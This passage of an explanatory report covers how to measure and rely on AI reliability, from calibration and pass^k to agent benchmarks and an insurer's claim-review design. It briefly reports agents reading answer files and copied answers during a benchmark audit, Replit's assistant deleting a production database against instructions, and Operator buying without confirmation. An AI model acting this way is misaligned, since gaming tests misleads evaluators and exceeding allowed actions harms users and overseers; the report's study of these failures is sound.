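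Still, a badly calibrated model's confidence can be useful if its wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than its right ones. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and somebody has time to check a fifth of all its answers. Random checking would find 20% of the errors. If confidence follows a bell curve for both right and wrong answers, checking the least confident fifth would find about 54% of the errors at an AUC of 0.78, the figure for GPT-4o's probabilities, but only about 29% at 0.59, the figure for people reading its answers. A developer with access to the probabilities can therefore find substantially more errors with little extra effort.

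*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on models' knowledge of themselves, reports that larger models are overconfident mainly on difficult tasks, while smaller models are overconfident about almost everything. It also describes a game in which models used their confidence effectively when answering factual and reasoning questions. Barkan and colleagues cite a comparison on trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which models predicted their own accuracy about as well as people did, or better.

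### Explanations that don't match the computation

When a user asks how a model reached an answer, the explanation is also generated text and can be wrong just as the answer can. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in a single forward pass. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum, and another computed the last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for instance, 95 is the only number in that range ending in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

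The model probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and separately learned to add, because its training text contains many descriptions of the schoolbook method and none of what its own layers do. Its explanation need not have been an attempt to mislead anyone.

Other models also add in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, a curve that circles as it rises. They propose that the models add by combining rotations, much as people add hours on a clock. On a ten-hour clock, nine hours after six o'clock is five o'clock, and 5 is the last digit of 36 + 59.

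The mismatch matters because different methods fail in different places. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that four models, which write sums from left to right, look only one digit ahead to decide whether to carry. In 147 + 254, the tens digits add up to 9, which suggests no carry, so a model using this shortcut starts its answer with 3. But the ones digits add up to 11, and the carried 1 turns the 9 into 10, so the answer is 401. Someone who believed the model used the schoolbook method would have no reason to trust this sum less than 147 + 231, where the shortcut works.

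When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, its answer can depend on the written steps. An explanation given afterwards can't have contributed to the answer, but it may still be worth reading as an argument. If the explanation is a proof or a calculation, a reader can check each step without knowing how the model found it. The explanation is much weaker evidence about whether the model will get the next case right, or about what influenced a decision. For example, a model that recommends refusing a loan may give a sensible account of the applicant's income and debts, but this account can't establish that the applicant's name made no difference.

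## How to measure reliability

We can measure how often a system goes wrong by giving it many tasks with checkable results and counting the failures. Neither the wording of an answer nor the model's own confidence is a dependable substitute. Most benchmarks summarize this count as average accuracy, the share of attempts that succeed, but two systems with the same average can behave very differently.

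### Two systems that both score 90%

Suppose two systems read invoices and enter the amounts in a company's accounts. The first is erratic and has a 90% chance of getting any invoice right on each attempt. The second is predictable and always gets the same 90% of invoices right and the other 10% wrong, perhaps because it can't read handwriting. Both score about 90% on a single test of 100 invoices.

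Repeating the test shows which system is predictable and which is erratic. The predictable system fails on the same ten invoices, while the erratic system fails on about ten again, only about one of which it failed on before. The company can send handwritten invoices to a person and leave the rest to the predictable system, but no such rule would work for the erratic one.

Two measures capture the difference. If $p_t$ is the chance of success on task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, then

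$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[1-(1-p_t)^k\bigr],\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^{\,k}$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed.

| System | Accuracy | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 90% | Over 99.99% | 43% |
| Predictable | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The erratic system is the better choice if a verifier, such as a test suite, can pick out a correct attempt from several. Without a verifier, a company that sends the system eight requests of the same kind will probably get at least one wrong result, so a high pass@k is a poor reason to leave a system unchecked.

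These two systems are the extremes. For any mix of easy and hard tasks with average accuracy $a$, pass^k lies between $a^k$ and $a$, so a system with 90% accuracy can have a pass^8 anywhere from 43% to 90%. Real agents fall in between. In the software tasks Nguyen and Fithian analysed, repeated attempts at the same task usually all succeeded or all failed, which is closer to the predictable system.

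To estimate pass^k, a tester has to run each task at least *k* times. If four runs out of five succeed, the tester can estimate pass^2 by counting the pairs of runs in which both succeeded. Five runs make ten pairs, and both runs succeeded in six of them, so the estimate is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

### Why identical runs differ

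Some variation between runs is deliberate. Software often draws the next token at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the token scores by the temperature before the softmax, so a low temperature gives the highest-scoring token more of the probability. At zero, the software always takes that token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time, but often it doesn't.

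The main reason is that computers round intermediate results, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A forward pass contains billions of additions, and providers run several users' requests together. The number of requests can affect how the hardware groups the additions, so a token's score may depend slightly on how busy the server is.

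Such a small difference matters only when two tokens are almost tied. But once it changes one token, the model continues from different text, and the two answers can diverge further. An agent might word its first search differently, find other pages and reach another conclusion. Live web pages can also change between runs.

### Princeton's measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt so far to measure reliability separately from accuracy. The Princeton University researchers took their categories from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

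The Princeton team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that test a general assistant on browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. Each agent attempted every task five times.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
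|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, actions and costs stay the same | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives small changes | Reworded instructions, changed data formats, tool faults |
| Predictability | Whether confidence indicates success | The agent rated its confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | A language model checked the record of each run |

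To score the consistency of outcomes, the researchers take the share $s$ of a task's runs that succeeded and calculate

$$(2s-1)^2$$

The agent's score is the average of its task scores. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Over very many runs, the predictable invoice system would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64.

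The preprint used a different formula for outcome consistency, which mistakenly gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all have the same outcome. The preprint's outcome-consistency scores therefore aren't comparable with the new ones. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the current results, explains the correction.

Two other scores compare the agent's actions across runs, one by how often each kind of action occurs and the other by their order. A third measures how much the cost varies between runs. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on another run of the same request is hard to budget for, even if it succeeds both times.

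Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% when someone rewords the instructions scores 0.9. For predictability, the researchers used the Brier score:

$$P=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the agent's confidence on task $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Confidence of 90% gives a squared error of 0.01 if the agent succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

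The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately, as

$$S=1-\Pr(\text{violation})\times\text{average severity of violations}$$

with severities of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. They left safety out of the total because averaging could hide a rare disaster, but the safety score has some of the same weakness. One agent on the tracker broke a rule in 6% of its tasks, with an average severity of about 0.5, and still scored 0.97.

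### Large gains in accuracy, small ones in reliability

On the tracker's leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. Part of the contrast comes from the scales, because an agent that fails every time counts as perfectly consistent. The separate scores of the least and most accurate agents are more informative than the total:

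| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Tasks without a rule violation | 67% | 99% |

The most accurate agent has far better calibration and rule-following, but its discrimination is close to the 0.5 that random confidence would give, so its confidence is almost useless for deciding which results to check. The best discrimination of any agent is 0.75.

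Across all 15 models, calibration and rule-following likewise improved noticeably, while consistency improved little. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The paper suggests that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier.

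Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Most agents handled tool faults well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. The most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

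As models become better calibrated, their remaining error can switch from overconfidence to underconfidence. In *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, Kirgis (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 gave a confidence of 25% on a web-search benchmark when its success rate was 75%. Kirgis, a Princeton researcher, suspects that developers overcorrected for the overconfidence of earlier models.

The study has several limits:

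- It covers two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and another scaffold could give a very different profile.
- With only 26 tasks, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Running each task five times reduces the part of that error due to luck on individual runs, but it doesn't add new kinds of task.
- Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so the researchers left them at their defaults. Some of their inconsistency may be ordinary random sampling, which the other models at temperature zero didn't have.
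- The safety scores depend on the judgment of a language model.
- The newest models tested are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody should assume that the scores apply to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

The benchmarks also needed repair. When the researchers audited their GAIA scaffold, they found that agents could open a file containing the correct answer, and that many had gone to websites that host copies of the answers. They blocked both routes for the final version. On τ-bench, removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy, but it improved calibration most, because an agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

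### Would a good enough model make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measures unless a model is perfectly accurate. A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always stating full confidence. But two imperfect models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the invoice systems do. A model can also do well on a benchmark and then do much worse when the wording changes.

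How accurate a model must be before a separate measure of reliability adds little depends on how often people use it. At 99% accuracy, pass^8 can't be lower than 92%, so a separate measure adds little for eight attempts. For a thousand attempts, even 99.9% accuracy guarantees a pass^1000 of only 37%. The objection will therefore hold for some occasional uses well before it holds for automated systems that handle the same request all day.

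Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who asks ten times for story ideas probably wants ten different answers. The researchers accept this and suggest that users drop or reweight the measures that don't suit their purpose.

### How many clean runs support a claim

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a system fails less than 1% of the time. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The usual standard is 95% confidence, which rules out any failure rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible solves

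$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Therefore, 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is under 1%, and a claim of under 0.1% requires 3,000. The same formula gives the 2.3% bound for the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded.

A developer can still support a claimed failure rate after a failure, but needs more trials. Supporting "under 1%" takes about 300 trials with no failures, 475 with one or 630 with two, and the developer should choose the number before starting. The system also has to be considerably better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. A system that fails 0.5% of the time satisfies the claim, but has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure.

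The rule sets too low a limit on the failure rate when the trials aren't independent. Ten runs on each of 30 invoices make 300 trials, but for a system like the predictable one, the nine repeats of each invoice add no information. The test then supports only a failure rate "under 10%" for new invoices. Repeated runs show how dependable a system is on the tasks tested, but the tester needs more tasks to learn how dependable it is on others.

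The bound also fails if the trials don't resemble actual use. A test on typed invoices gives no bound for handwritten ones, and a test on ordinary requests gives none for attacks, because attackers look for inputs that make the model fail. The bound also no longer applies if the provider updates the model or the developer changes the prompt or a tool, because the trials tested a different system.

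Failures that the checker misses don't count. If the checker catches only half of all failures, 300 trials with no detected failures show at best that the failure rate is under 2%.

Choosing which results to report can be as misleading. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a system, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and reports only a version that completes 300 trials without a failure. There is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Fixing the failures and rerunning the same 300 cases has a similar problem, because the developer has fitted the system to those cases. Testing the chosen or repaired version on new tasks avoids both problems.

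No practical number of tests is enough for very rare, very serious failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this target would take three billion flight hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers therefore also have to rely on the design, such as software that makes the dangerous action impossible.

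### From test results to real work

Even a large, careful test measures performance only on the tasks it includes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often coding agents finished tasks from the company's own researchers without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

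Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, called the second result a 75% failure rate, which is too harsh because the 75% includes tasks that the agent completed after a person stepped in.

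OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the figures don't isolate improvements in the agents. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the work to two fifths, the average rises from 36% to 47% although the agents haven't improved. An earlier report in the series, from September, found a notable increase in monitoring between January and August. But in this simplified example, monitoring would have to grow from nothing to about 40% of the work to raise the average from 25% to 46% by itself, so the agents have probably improved too. The figures could also understate the improvement if researchers gave better agents harder tasks.

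For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success from the records and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so figures from the two reports shouldn't be combined.

### Why benchmarks predict longer horizons

Naam compared the internal figures from OpenAI and Google with METR-style time horizons predicted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models on 1 September, the predicted horizon was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's internal horizon was about 12 minutes. The 33-fold gap is the fairer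 comparison because it uses matched models.

METR did not measure the horizons in this comparison, and the conversion may account for some of the gap. A rough check is to fit METR's type of curve to OpenAI's success rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups of tasks:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
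| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October estimate of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12 minutes. Naam also points out that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts predicted, and the fitted horizon hardly grew either. But the fitted horizon extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. It also shares a weakness with METR's own 80% horizons, in that better results on long tasks can keep it from rising.

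The 50% horizon is much closer to the data. It grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, compared with METR's 3.6 months. At 2.2 hours, it is about a twelfth of the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues found for the best public models. Without Naam's conversion, the gap is smaller than 33-fold but still large.

Naam attributes the gap to the kind of tasks in benchmarks. A benchmark needs results that a program can mark as right or wrong, which favours clear-cut tasks, while real work is messier. METR's own finding that models are weaker on tasks requiring judgment supports this explanation. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also reports that OpenAI researchers criticized their agents' research judgment in interviews.

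Differences in how people estimate human time could also explain much of a twelvefold gap, even if the agents are equally capable. METR times people who are new to a project, and newcomers took at least five times as long as the regular maintainers to repair METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates describe its experienced researchers, a task it counts as three hours might take a newcomer 15 hours or more.

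Measured reliability also depends on what counts as success. Unlike a benchmark task, which comes with complete instructions, a colleague's request often leaves something out. If someone steps in to supply a missing detail, or because they have changed their mind, the task no longer counts as unassisted. Some requests may be impossible, such as finding a bug that doesn't exist. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so impossible tasks shorten the 80% horizon far more than the 50% one.

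The published figures can't separate these explanations, but a fairly simple experiment could. OpenAI could keep a fixed sample of past requests, record how long its own staff and newcomers each take on them, and run every new model on the same sample several times. The mix of tasks would stay constant, and comparing the two groups' times would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of people.

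## How to decide which tasks to rely on a model for

An error rate alone doesn't settle whether to use a model. A rate of 3% may be fine for sorting mail but too high for paying claims, and a deployer can often lower it by giving the model less to do. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claim files a year, each about 40 pages long, and wants a system to extract the total it owes on each one. The files contain invoices, repair estimates, letters and forms, and some pages are scans. The insurer can decide what to rely on a model for in six steps:

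1. List what a correct answer requires.
2. Move whatever the model does badly to code, search or a database.
3. Find out who or what can check the result, and at what cost.
4. Test the system on the insurer's own files.
5. Decide how much the system may do alone, according to how severe and how reversible an error would be.
6. Test again when the model or the files change.

### What a correct total requires

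"Extract the total" sounds like a single skill, but it involves most of the limits described so far.

| Requirement | Example in a claim file | What should handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact characters | Amounts, dates, policy numbers | Code that copies them from the page |
| Sequential steps | Adding 30 amounts | Code |
| Long input | A credit note on page 38 that cancels an invoice on page 6 | The model, reading the whole file |
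| Rare facts | The customer's deductible | The insurer's database |
| Untrusted text | A letter from the claimant | The model, with no power to pay or send anything |
| Many actions | Opening files, recording totals, paying | Ordinary software, in a fixed order |

Forty pages is perhaps 30,000 tokens, far less than a million-token context window, so length alone should not be a problem for a current model. But combining distant passages is harder than finding them, so the insurer should test cases like the credit note separately.

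The number of amounts probably matters more than the number of pages. If a file contains 30 amounts and the model copies each one correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all of them right in 97% of files. If it copies each one correctly 99% of the time, that falls to 74%.

### Giving the model less to do

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that summarized industrial logs. All its outputs were valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, but none met the data contract, the agreed rules for what the output must contain. For each field, the engineers determined whether software could fill it or a model was needed.

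In the new design, the model answers only specific questions, such as which section a log entry belongs in, and each answer includes the entry's identifier. Microsoft's code then builds every record from the original entry and adds only the fields requested from the model. Compliance with the contract rose from 0% to 100%, but compliance concerns only a record's form, so a compliant record can still be in the wrong section.

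The insurer could do something similar. Text-recognition software lists every amount in the file and gives each an identifier. The model labels each identifier as payable, duplicate, subtotal or irrelevant. Code then looks up the digits, adds the payable amounts and subtracts the deductible. The model never writes an amount, so it can't turn 1,530 into 1,350. It can still label a subtotal as payable, which would count some costs twice. The text-recognition software can also misread a digit.

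### What review costs

Suppose the redesigned system gets 97% of totals right, each error costs the insurer $200 on average, and it costs $4 to have a person review a file. Of the 10,000 totals, 300 are wrong. With no review, the errors cost $60,000. Perfect review of every file costs $40,000. If the insurer reviews a share $f$ of the files and catches a share $g$ of the errors, the total is

$$\text{cost}=\$40{,}000\,f+\$60{,}000\,(1-g)$$

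Reviewing the least confident 10% of files costs $4,000. If those files contain 80% of the errors, 60 errors remain and the total cost is $16,000. If they contain only 30%, 210 errors remain and the total is $46,000, more than it costs to review everything. The system's accuracy and the amount of review are the same in both cases, so the $30,000 difference comes entirely from discrimination, which is how well the system's confidence separates right totals from wrong ones. Reviewing a tenth of the files is cheaper than reviewing all of them only if that tenth contains more than 40% of the errors.

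The next table uses AUC to measure discrimination and assumes, as before, that confidence follows a bell curve for both right and wrong answers.

| AUC | Errors caught in the least confident 10% | Cost of reviewing 10% | Cheapest share to review | Cost at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 13% | $56,000 | Practically all | $40,000 |
| 0.71 | 30% | $46,000 | 56% | $33,000 |
| 0.94 | 80% | $16,000 | 19% | $13,000 |

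The insurer spends the least by reviewing each file whose chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of review. Here the cut-off is 4/200, or 2%. Calibration matters because the insurer has to know which confidence score corresponds to a 2% chance of error.

No agent that Rabanser and colleagues tested had an AUC above 0.75. Confidence may predict errors better for extracting totals than it did for those tasks, but an insurer that hasn't measured this shouldn't plan on reviewing only a tenth of its files.

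These figures are correct only if reviewers catch every error they see. If they catch only two thirds, reviewing everything costs $60,000, the same as no review. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in 97 files out of 100 can easily start approving files without checking them. The insurer can measure what share of errors reviewers catch by planting known errors among the files.

Claims also vary widely around the $200 average. Where an error would cost $5,000, review is worth $4 even if the chance of an error is only one in 1,250. A person should therefore review the largest claims, however confident the system is.

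Better tools can make review cheaper. Lefkowitz (2026), in *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?*, complains that chatbots warn users to check the answers but give them no tools for checking. He proposes a checkbox and a space for notes beside every claim. He also wants ordinary software to extract word-for-word quotations, which would appear in larger type than the model's text. The insurer's tool could show each amount next to an image of the page it came from. If that cut the cost of a review from $4 to $1, the insurer could review all 10,000 files for $10,000, less than any option in the table.

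### Checks that withhold and checks that correct

Developers often check a model's output with more model calls, either by taking a vote across several runs or by having the model look for mistakes in its own answer. In 2026, InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reported a benchmark of six checking layers. Voting and self-correction recovered no accuracy and only withheld doubtful records. Deterministic checks, which ordinary code runs the same way every time, did better than paid models. The quality of the first extraction limited how well the whole pipeline could perform.

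InfoQ recommends tracking yield, the share of all cases for which a system delivers a correct answer, as well as accuracy. Suppose the insurer's system records a total only when three runs agree. The runs disagree on 800 files, including 200 of the 300 that a single run would have gotten wrong. Of the 9,200 totals the system records, 9,100 are right, so accuracy rises from 97% to 98.9%. But yield falls from 97% to 91%.

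That can still save money. If a person reviews the 800 withheld files, the review costs $3,200 and the 100 remaining errors cost $20,000, for a total of $23,200, compared with $60,000 without review. In this case, the insurer can use voting to choose which files a person should review, but not to replace that person.

Voting can correct errors when the right answer is the most common one, as it was at every step of the million-move Tower of Hanoi. But *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* found that language models' failures follow strong systematic patterns. If a hospital prints its subtotals in the same column as its charges, all three runs may count them twice and agree on the wrong total.

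Training a model to judge its own answers may not catch such errors either. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their real accuracy. In other subjects it tracked consistency instead, meaning how strongly a model favoured one answer over the others. A model that makes the same mistake every time is consistent, so both its confidence score and a vote could miss the error. An insurer that trains a confidence score on motor claims should measure again how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones before using it on health claims.

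Deterministic checks can catch shared errors because they use facts that the model's answer didn't depend on. The lines of an invoice have to add up to its printed total, the treatment has to fall within the policy period, and no invoice number should appear twice. In the hospital example, the amounts labelled payable would add up to more than the printed total, so the check would fail even if every run agreed. But these checks can't recover a page that the scanner skipped, which is one reason to improve the first extraction before adding more layers.

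### What a proof checker guarantees

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. A system with a sound verifier can keep trying until an answer passes, and that answer will be right. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, this takes 100 attempts on average. A verifier that accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones is much less useful for this model, because in 10,000 attempts it would accept, on average, 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones.

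Proof checkers such as Lean are very nearly sound. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* describes how dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a formal version for Lean, which Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse*.

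A proof this large could contain many mistakes, and a single one could invalidate it. The agents lose time when they get a step wrong, but the proof checker keeps that step out of the finished proof. Readers can therefore rely on the result without knowing the agents' error rate.

The checker doesn't establish that the formal statement is the one people meant. Fermat's theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy

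$$a^n+b^n=c^n\qquad (n>2)$$

If the formal version allowed $a$ to be zero, it would be false, since $0^3+1^3=1^3$, and the agents could never prove it. A formal version that covers too little is more dangerous. If it covered only $n=4$, the agents could prove it with an argument that Fermat found, and the checker would correctly accept the proof even though it doesn't establish the full theorem.

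People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, and confirm that the proof doesn't assume anything extra. The statement of Fermat's theorem is one line about whole numbers. The statement of the Unique Games Conjecture takes more care to check. It concerns puzzles in which each constraint links two variables so that the value of either one determines the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the constraints can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. A formal version has to define the puzzles, NP-hardness and efficient computation, and a mistake in any of these definitions could change what the theorem means.

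The insurer faces the same problem with much weaker verifiers. An invoice can add up correctly but belong to a different accident. The insurer also has to define "the total it owes" precisely enough to check, including how to count sales tax and partly covered treatments.

### Testing on the insurer's own files

Published scores, even for similar tasks, are a poor substitute for testing a model on one's own cases. Fronset's *Scores You Can — and Cannot — Trust Yet* (2026), a vendor's report on its own benchmark, gives GPT-5.4 Nano 9.46 out of 10 for extracting structured data but 4.53 for extracting factual claims from text. The scores also cover only the answers a model returned. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored higher on structured extraction, at 9.67, but answered only 40% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-5.4 Nano. Fronset considered 74% of its 11,284 results too uncertain to rank.

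Guo's doctoral thesis proposes a method that would make some of this testing unnecessary. For each limit, it gives a boundary that a deployer can calculate in advance, a penalty for crossing it and a design rule. The format is useful, but the evidence that architecture fixes such boundaries is weak, as the experiments on the "deterministic horizon" showed. A formula based on layers and vector widths also cannot predict how often a hospital's invoices will cause a model to make errors.

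A reasonable test for the insurer would use 1,000 randomly chosen past files. Staff should work out each total without seeing the system's answer, because people who see an answer first tend to adopt it. The test should run the whole system, including the text recognition and the code. Rare kinds of file, such as handwritten ones and those in foreign currencies, need an extra sample, scored separately so that it doesn't distort the average.

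At a 3% error rate, the 1,000 files would contain about 30 errors, which is too few to measure discrimination precisely but enough to tell the two earlier cases apart. The least confident 100 files would contain about 24 of the errors in the good case and about nine in the bad one. The insurer can therefore use the test to learn whether selective review will cost about $16,000 or about $46,000.

Small differences in score between two candidate systems deserve less weight. Airbnb's *From weeks to a day* gives the example of 0.812 and 0.819, and counts a difference as meaningful only if it holds when the judges, the metric versions and the way cases are sampled change. This matters most when a language model does the grading. The insurer's task has an advantage here, because most totals can be compared with a known figure.

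### How much the system may do alone

The right level of autonomy depends on the action as well as on the error rate. The same extracted total can lead to actions with very different consequences:

| Action | Consequence of an error | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Record a draft total | Staff can correct it at any time | The system |
| Pay a small claim that passes every check | The insurer can recover some overpayments | The system, up to a fixed limit and after a day's delay |
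| Pay a large claim | A large loss | A person approves each payment |
| Reject a claim | An injured person may go without money and never appeal | A person, who uses the total as one piece of evidence |

The payment software has to enforce these limits, because a model might not follow an instruction in its prompt. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and how OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without getting the required confirmation from the user.

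Expected cost is a good guide to errors that the insurer can absorb many times, but a poor one when a single error could bankrupt it. If each file had one chance in ten million of causing a $10 million loss, the expected cost would rise by only $1 per file, and no practical test could detect the risk, yet the insurer might not survive the loss. A fixed limit on payments prevents such a loss whatever the model's error rate.

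The insurer can also extend the system's autonomy in stages. At first the system works alongside the staff without affecting any payment. Next, a person reviews every total, and later only the doubtful ones. The insurer uses the record from each stage to decide whether to move to the next.

### When to test again

The insurer has to repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt, the text recognition or the files change. The files might change because a large hospital redesigns its invoices or the insurer starts selling travel policies.

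InfoQ's *Engineering Around Non-Determinism* describes how to handle such changes in another regulated task, drafting reports of suspicious financial activity. Before each release, the developers run the system on a "golden dataset", a set of cases with agreed answers. An automatic pass-or-fail rule, called a release gate, blocks any version that falls short. People still review the drafts. The insurer could use its 1,000 test files this way, but it should replace some of them regularly so that the developers don't fit the system to them.

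The insurer also needs to sample the totals that nobody reviewed. Otherwise it will learn only of errors that its checks flag or its customers report, and customers are less likely to report an overpayment. Reviewing 200 accepted files a month would cost $800. It would find about two errors if 1% of the accepted totals were wrong, and about ten if the rate had risen to 5%.

A better model can also change how much review is worth paying for. At 99% accuracy, the errors cost $20,000 without any review, so spending $40,000 to review every file no longer makes sense. Selective review is still worthwhile if confidence still separates right totals from wrong ones reasonably well.

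### What developers should disclose and deployers must find out

Only the insurer can measure how its system handles its files. To make that easier, developers should publish the scaffold and reasoning setting behind each score on their general tests, the variation between runs, and separate figures for wrong and declined answers. They should also give notice before changing a model that deployers have already tested.

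Some of this information appears in system cards, where developers report their tests of a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, for instance, includes the long-input scores given earlier but no error rate for 40-page claim files.

Access to a model's outputs and controls matters as much as disclosure. An article from the publisher O'Reilly argues that the access model providers offer determines how reliable other companies' products can be. For example, if a provider doesn't make token probabilities available, a deployer can't use them to choose which answers to check.

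The EU's AI Act makes part of this division of responsibility a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 13* (European Commission) requires providers to give deployers instructions for use that state the system's tested and expected accuracy, any known circumstances that may affect it, and the measures for human oversight. *Article 15* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy, so a system can comply with both and still make too many errors for a particular insurer.

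The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of deployers. They must follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, and monitor the system. They must make sure any input data they control is relevant and representative, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law.

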